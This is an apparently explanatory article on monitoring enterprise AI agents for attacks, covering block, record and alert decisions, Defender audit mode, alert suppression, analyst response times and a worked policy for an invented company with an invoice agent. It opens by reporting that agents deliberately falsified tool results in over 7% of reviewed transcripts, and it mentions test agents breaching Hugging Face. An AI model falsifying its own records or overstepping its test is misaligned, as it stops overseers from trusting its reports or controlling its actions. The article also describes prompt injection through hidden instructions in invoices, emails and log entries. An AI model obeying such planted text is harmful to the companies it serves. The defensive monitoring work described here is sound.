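Investigators can't fully rely on an agent's own transcript either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review of about 1,300 transcripts by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. More than 7% contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples were easy to spot, but they are a good reason to check transcripts against records that the agent can't alter.

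OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test.

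OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside review by METR and Redwood does not confirm this, as it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. That rate matters more under the new rule, because any false alarm that staff can't resolve in 30 minutes now interrupts an experiment.

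## Deciding what to block, what to record and what to send to a person

OpenAI's new rule is to pause any activity that triggers an alert staff can't quickly dismiss. That suits a hacking test, which can wait. A company whose agents process invoices and answer customers needs more options. When a detector flags an action, the company can block it, record it, alert someone, or combine these, and it should decide on each separately.

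### What each decision depends on

Whether to block depends on how much damage the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is to be hostile. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is hostile, H the damage a hostile one would cause, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

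If a fraudulent payment would cost a company $50,000 it could never recover, and delaying an honest one costs $50 in staff time, the company should block any payment with more than a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. If an agent tries to delete a folder that staff can restore from a backup for $100, and a wrong block again costs $50, the threshold rises to a 33% chance that the deletion is a mistake. Nobody can estimate such costs precisely, but these thresholds are so far apart that rough estimates are enough to distinguish the two cases.

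An alert takes perhaps 15 minutes of an analyst's time, and it is worth sending only if the analyst could still prevent something. If a detector blocks a payment because the bank account is new, a clerk can phone the supplier without involving the SOC. If it blocks a search caused by an instruction hidden in an email, the same email may also be in other agents' mailboxes, so an analyst still has work to do.

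A detector can therefore be accurate enough to justify blocking actions but not alerting people. In the earlier example of 100,000 daily calls, about 0.9% of flagged calls were hostile. If the same were true of flagged payments, blocking them would be worthwhile at the costs above. But to find one attack, an analyst would have to investigate about 106 alerts, which would take more than 26 hours.

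Recording a detection usually has fewer drawbacks than blocking the action or sending it to a person, so a company can record even doubtful detections in case later evidence connects them. But Microsoft charges Sentinel customers for the records it creates when it summarises patterns of events, and records of agents' work often contain private text.

### Starting in audit mode

In November, Microsoft's *defender news* announced the general availability of runtime protection for local agents on Windows. In block mode, Defender stops a suspicious action and notifies the user, while in audit mode it lets the action continue. Microsoft says both modes raise an alert, so audit mode protects users from wrong blocks but doesn't reduce the SOC's workload.

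Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices where people actively use agents. Security staff review the alerts for one to two weeks and report false positives to Microsoft. They then extend audit mode to more devices, and switch to block mode only where the alerts have proved accurate.

This is good advice for coding agents, which produce plenty of activity in two weeks, but a less active agent may need longer. At 40 invoices a week, the invoice agent would produce enough harmless cases in two weeks to certify a 5% limit on false alarms, but not a 1% limit.

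Audit mode also lets real attacks through, and an analyst can't step in quickly enough to stop them. Trent notes in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that there are only milliseconds to stop a tool call.

A company can use different modes for different rules and agents. For agents connected through Agent 365, Trent recommends keeping the default rule, which only audits, and adding rules that block high-confidence threats, such as passwords in a tool call or messages to untrusted domains. Administrators can apply the blocking rules to a few agents first. A rule that holds payments to unfamiliar bank accounts could start blocking on the first day, because holding a legitimate payment by mistake does little harm.

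Copilot Studio's webhook accepts only "approve" or "block", but a company that runs its own detector can imitate audit mode by approving every call and recording the ones it would have blocked. In either case, someone should set a date to review the results. Otherwise the trial can become permanent, and the company will learn about thefts that it could have stopped.

### Alerts or searchable records

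Defender raises an alert for every detection on a local agent. For tool calls that go through the Agent 365 gateway, according to Trent, Defender instead stores audited and blocked actions as "behaviors" without opening an incident, and analysts can search these or use them to build their own alerts.

Microsoft describes behaviors as a type of data between raw events and alerts. They are for "low-fidelity" detections, which may not justify an alert but can help an investigator understand what happened. Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors online services, is moving detections from alerts to behaviors to reduce false positives. It produced both at first, but Microsoft has since turned off the corresponding alert policies by default.

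That page confirms what behaviors are, but not that Defender uses them for agents. The detections it lists include mass downloads and sign-ins from places too far apart to travel between in the time between them, but none are for agents. Microsoft writes in its overview of agent security that Defender reports blocked actions in alerts. Both accounts could be right if one block produces both a behavior and an alert. A company can check by triggering a harmless block through the gateway and searching for it in both the behaviors and the alerts.

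Storing weak detections keeps them out of the analysts' queue, but then nobody sees them unless a person searches for them or a rule turns them into alerts. In Microsoft's example, a rule raises an alert when particular high-risk users download files in bulk, while other users' bulk downloads stay recorded as behaviors. A company could treat agents the same way, sending an unusual search by the invoice agent to an analyst but only recording the same search by an agent that answers questions about holiday dates.

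Elastic also makes this distinction. Its *M365 Defender Alerts Signal* is a "building block" rule that collects Defender's alerts as low-severity events for correlation and threat hunting. A company that sends its alerts to another system should check how that system ranks them, since an alert that is urgent in Defender could be recorded there as a low-severity event.

### Grouping, context and suppression

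An agent that keeps retrying can set off many alerts in one task, as Codex did with certutil. Even a single action can set off more than one, as when Appel's test prompt to Claude Code produced one alert for a suspicious prompt injection and another for malware. Grouping alerts from the same agent and task into one case lets an analyst see the whole sequence and keeps two analysts from investigating parts of it separately.

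Grouping alerts by agent alone would be too broad. If 500 employees share an agent, analysts could miss an attack in one conversation because its alerts were added to a case about another. Analysts can also miss an attack that gets worse within a well-defined group, so an agent that moves from a blocked search to an attempted email should trigger a new notification within the same case. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* lists a preview feature, available from 17 November 2026, that lets customers group alerts by time frame and matching criteria. It combines only alerts from the same custom rule, so companies still depend on Defender's automatic correlation to connect alerts from different rules.

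Each alert should include the text that influenced the agent, the proposed tool call and the detector's decision. It should also identify the agent, its owner, and the user or email that started the task. An analyst needs the text to distinguish an injection from an unusual but legitimate request, and may need the agent's identity to know which agent to stop. In its November announcement, Microsoft promises agent and session context in every alert about a local agent. As with traces, sensitive text can stay in a restricted store, with a link to it in the alert.

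Turning off a rule that produces many harmless alerts also removes its protection against real attacks. Narrowing the rule avoids this. For example, the Expand.exe rule that produced many "critical" verdicts for one Intezer customer could exempt cases where an approved coding agent unpacks files in its own setup folder. The SIEM should still record the exempted events, because a hijacked coding agent might do the same thing. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* recommends defining normal behaviour for each agent identity and testing thresholds repeatedly on real data.

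An exemption can become dangerous when the agent changes. Suppose a SOC turns off alerts about the invoice agent emailing new addresses because the agent sends only payment confirmations. Six months later, a developer gives the agent access to customer contracts, which it could now email to a thief without triggering an alert. If every exemption has an owner and expires after 90 days or when the agent gets a new tool, someone has to reconsider it.

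Vendors suppress alerts too. Microsoft's built-in tuning rules, which became generally available in April 2026, suppress alerts about common benign activity in Defender for Endpoint and Defender for Office 365. Since customers didn't write these rules, they should assign someone to review which alerts are being hidden.

Reviewers need to investigate a random sample of suppressed detections as thoroughly as ordinary alerts. Otherwise, suppression always looks successful, because the number of alerts falls and nobody notices any attacks among the suppressed detections.

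Repeated blocks should also trigger an alert. According to Microsoft, blocking a Copilot Studio agent's action produces only an "informative" alert. But if a detector has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The successful attempt may produce no alert, so the earlier blocks could be the only warning.

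One possible rule is to raise an ordinary alert when three blocks in a day involve the same sender, user or agent. The rule has to count blocks before any suppression hides them. Microsoft says its built-in alert tuning handles informational and low-severity alerts in the background. The documented scope of that tuning doesn't include Copilot Studio, but administrators should still confirm that Copilot Studio alerts at those severities remain visible.

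### Noticing when alerts stop

A week without alerts may mean that nobody attacked, or that the alerts aren't arriving. For example, according to Microsoft's documentation, Defender blocks without raising an alert when the Microsoft 365 connector is off. Blocked prompts can also be missing from searches, so a rule that counts repeated blocks could count too few.

Comparing two sources can expose such gaps. *Control 1.8* recommends checking the Power Platform admin center's analytics and the audit logs in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. Purview has its own fields for detected jailbreaks and indirect injections. Verboon's *Copilot Defender Threat Protection* provides a search that lists blocked agent actions from a separate activity table, along with the detection that caused each block. An analyst can match these actions to alerts by agent and time. The totals may differ simply because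 one block can produce two alerts.

This comparison needs blocks to compare, and regular harmless tests can supply them. A reader of Appel's guide reported that Microsoft's test prompt produced no alert even though every setting was on. One successful test at setup isn't enough, because the same fault could appear months later.

Each morning, a scheduled job could send the invoice agent an invoice from a fictional supplier, containing a hidden instruction to search for a project that doesn't exist. The job would then confirm that the detector blocked the search, the log recorded it and the alert reached the SOC's queue. Software can then close the test alert, but filtering it out any earlier would leave part of the path untested.

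Between tests, an alarm can report that logs have stopped. Coding agents that perform 3,000 tasks in an eight-hour day average about 94 every 15 minutes, so 15 minutes without a log almost certainly means a fault. The invoice agent handles only about one invoice an hour. If invoices arrive at random, a given three-hour period has a 5% chance of being empty, so an alarm triggered by three hours of silence would often be false. Test events are more useful for an agent this quiet. The alarm should run on a separate system from the SIEM, because a SIEM that has failed may be unable to report its own failure.

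A search can miss events even when their logs arrive. Elastic's Defender rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes of data. If it selects records by when the event happened, it will never find one that arrives ten minutes late. The rule also creates at most 100 alerts per run, so a burst of trivial events could use up the limit and leave an important event without an alert.

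### How fast a person should respond

*Control 1.8*, which comes from the community-written FSI-AgentGov project, sets response times for three groups of agents:

| Agents | Runtime protection | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Optional; log only | Best effort |
| Team | Required; block and log | 4 hours |
| Enterprise | Maximum; block and investigate | 15 minutes, following an incident playbook |

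Setting deadlines in advance usefully forces a company to decide which alerts can wait. But the tiers, like the guide's advice on failing open, have the weakness of depending mainly on who uses an agent. Alerts from a finance team's invoice agent would probably fall into the four-hour group, while alerts from a personal agent with access to payments might only be logged.

Even a 15-minute response is too slow to prevent the first theft, so the block has to stop it. A quick response limits further harm, such as more emails or the same attack on other agents. The shortest deadline should therefore apply to agents that can repeat serious harm quickly.

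The guide also doesn't define when the response period starts or what counts as a response. For team agents, it requires only a daily review of content-filter records, so an event that appears only in those records could wait nearly a day before anyone starts a four-hour response.

Meeting a 15-minute deadline takes more spare capacity than it might seem. If one analyst receives an average of two alerts an hour, arriving at random, and spends an average of 15 minutes on each, the analyst is busy only half the time, but about 30% of alerts wait longer than 15 minutes. This estimate uses the standard formula for a single queue in which handling times vary exponentially. A company should reserve the deadline for a small number of alerts and let analysts interrupt other work to handle them.

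Confirmed attacks can also bring legal deadlines. *Control 1.8* lists New York's requirement that financial firms notify the state regulator of certain cybersecurity events within 72 hours, and leaves the reporting decision to compliance and legal staff.

### Letting software sort the alerts

If detectors flag 300 tasks a day and an analyst needs 15 minutes to investigate each, the work takes 75 hours a day, far more than most teams can spare. Triage software could examine all 300. If it wrongly dismissed a real threat once in every 1,000 flagged tasks, that would happen about every three days. A person who rechecked 10 of the 300 each day would have a 1 in 30 chance of finding any particular mistake.

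An attacker may also be able to cause mistakes, because a triage model reads text that the attacker wrote. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested a language model that analyses incidents and recommends responses. Three of the four authors work for the security company Clone Systems. They put 200 hostile prompts into realistic log entries and mixed in 1,000 harmless log lines:

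| Setup | Hostile entries caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.31 s |
| Full filter, which uses extra model calls | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Small model first, full filter only for suspicious entries | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.18 s |

The full filter takes 14 seconds, which is acceptable for sorting alerts but too slow for tool calls that must be approved within a second. The small model saves time by letting most entries skip the full filter, but the analyst gets no warning of the 42% of attacks it misses. Sending the entries it judged "harmless" to the full filter as well raised detection to 95%, but took an average of 3.64 model calls per request, compared with 3.00 for the full filter alone.

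The tests used one fairly small model, so they don't show how well current leading models would do. The harmless lines came from ordinary server logs. Records of agents' conversations contain many legitimate instructions, so the filter might block more harmless lines in them.

Koutidis and colleagues also limited what a misled model could do. The model could only choose from a short list of responses, such as blocking an IP address or quarantining a file. Other software checked the values, built the command, enforced waiting periods between repeated actions and recorded each action. In a live exercise, these controls stopped the model's observed errors before any command ran.

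A correctly formatted IP address could still belong to an honest supplier, and blocking it would help an attacker who wanted to disrupt the company. Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026) studies that risk and calls for safeguards that account for privileges. Koutidis and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop or running the system with a delay.

Triage software can reasonably collect evidence, group alerts and raise their priority, because mistakes in those tasks mostly waste time. Closing alerts needs more caution, but software could close those about agents that can do little harm, with people rechecking a random sample. For the invoice agent, which produces few alerts, automatic closure would save almost no time and could hide an expensive theft.

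### A policy for a company with an invoice agent

The following policy is for an invented company whose agents perform about 10,000 tasks each working day. The SOC can spend eight analyst hours a day on them:

- 16 alerts at 15 minutes each take 240 minutes.
- A random sample of 10 unalerted detections, also at 15 minutes each, takes 150 minutes.
- The remaining 90 minutes are for busy days and real incidents.

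The company counts alarms per task and divides the alert budget according to what each group of agents can do:

| Agents | Tasks a day | Harmless tasks that may raise an alert | False alerts a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoice agent | 8 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Coding agents | 3,000 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| Public support chatbot | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| Internal question-answering agents | 5,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 |
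| Total | 10,008 | | 12.9 |

This leaves about three alerts a day for repeated blocks and real attacks. The invoice agent can have by far the most sensitive threshold because it handles so few tasks. A 5% rate for the coding agents would produce 150 false alerts a day.

Certifying the 0.2% limit would take about 1,500 tasks that people had confirmed as harmless. The company can instead run the detectors in audit mode, which logs their output, and raise each threshold until the number of alarms fits the budget. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the number of alarms is a good estimate of the workload. It doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

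If two tasks a day are hostile and the thresholds catch one of them, about 7% of the alerts will be real. The company also records every task that scores above a lower threshold, about 3% of tasks or 300 a day, to preserve some evidence of the other attack.

The next table sets out what happens to particular events. Every row produces a record.

| Event | Block the action? | Who hears about it, and when |
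|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent plans a search that the invoice doesn't call for | Yes | An analyst, within 15 minutes |
| An invoice gives a new bank account for a known supplier | Yes, until someone confirms the account | A payments clerk, the same day; an analyst if the supplier denies the change |
| A coding agent reads a suspected prompt injection | Yes, after a two-week audit period | An analyst, within four hours, or 15 minutes if the agent has opened a file of passwords |
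| A coding agent runs without permission prompts | No | The engineering manager, in a weekly list |
| A visitor asks the chatbot about its sources | No | Nobody, unless the visitor asks five such questions in one session |
| Any agent has three blocked actions in a day from the same source | Already blocked | An analyst, within four hours |
| The invoice agent's detector or logs stop working | Yes, all of its tool calls | The on-call engineer, within 15 minutes |

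The clerk phones a number already on file, since the number on a fraudulent invoice may belong to the thief. To meet the 15-minute deadline without night shifts, the company pauses the invoice agent outside working hours and lets invoices wait until morning. It can't pause the public chatbot at those hours, so it removes customer records from the chatbot's knowledge base.

If false alerts were independent, chance alone would produce more than 16 on about one day in six. On those days, analysts can use the spare 90 minutes. If alerts exceed the budget for a week, the SOC narrows the noisiest rule or requests more hours rather than silently dropping the excess.

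The daily sample can reveal a common problem within weeks, but it will probably miss a single theft. If analysts check 50 recorded detections in a week and find no attacks, up to 5.8% of the week's 1,500 detections, or about 87, could still be real attacks (with 95% confidence). After 12 weeks and 600 checks with no attacks found, that upper limit falls to 0.5%, or about 1.5 a day.

For that reason, the company also runs 20 varied test attacks a month and tracks two sets of measures:

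| Missed incidents | Workload |
|---|---|
| Test attacks caught, and whether each produced an alert | Alerts a day, compared with the budget of 16 |
| Real threats found in the random sample | Average minutes per alert |
| Incidents first reported by a supplier, a customer or the bank | Share of alerts answered after the deadline |
| Time from the first recorded sign of an attack to a person's response | Harmless tasks blocked, and time spent repairing them |

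The SOC needs both sets because it can improve one at the expense of the other. For example, raising the thresholds might reduce alerts from 13 a day to 6 but also reduce the number of test attacks caught from 18 of 20 to 11. With only 20 tests, catching 18 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%, so a change of one or two would mean little. A drop of seven is large enough to justify restoring the old thresholds and looking for a narrower way to reduce false alerts.
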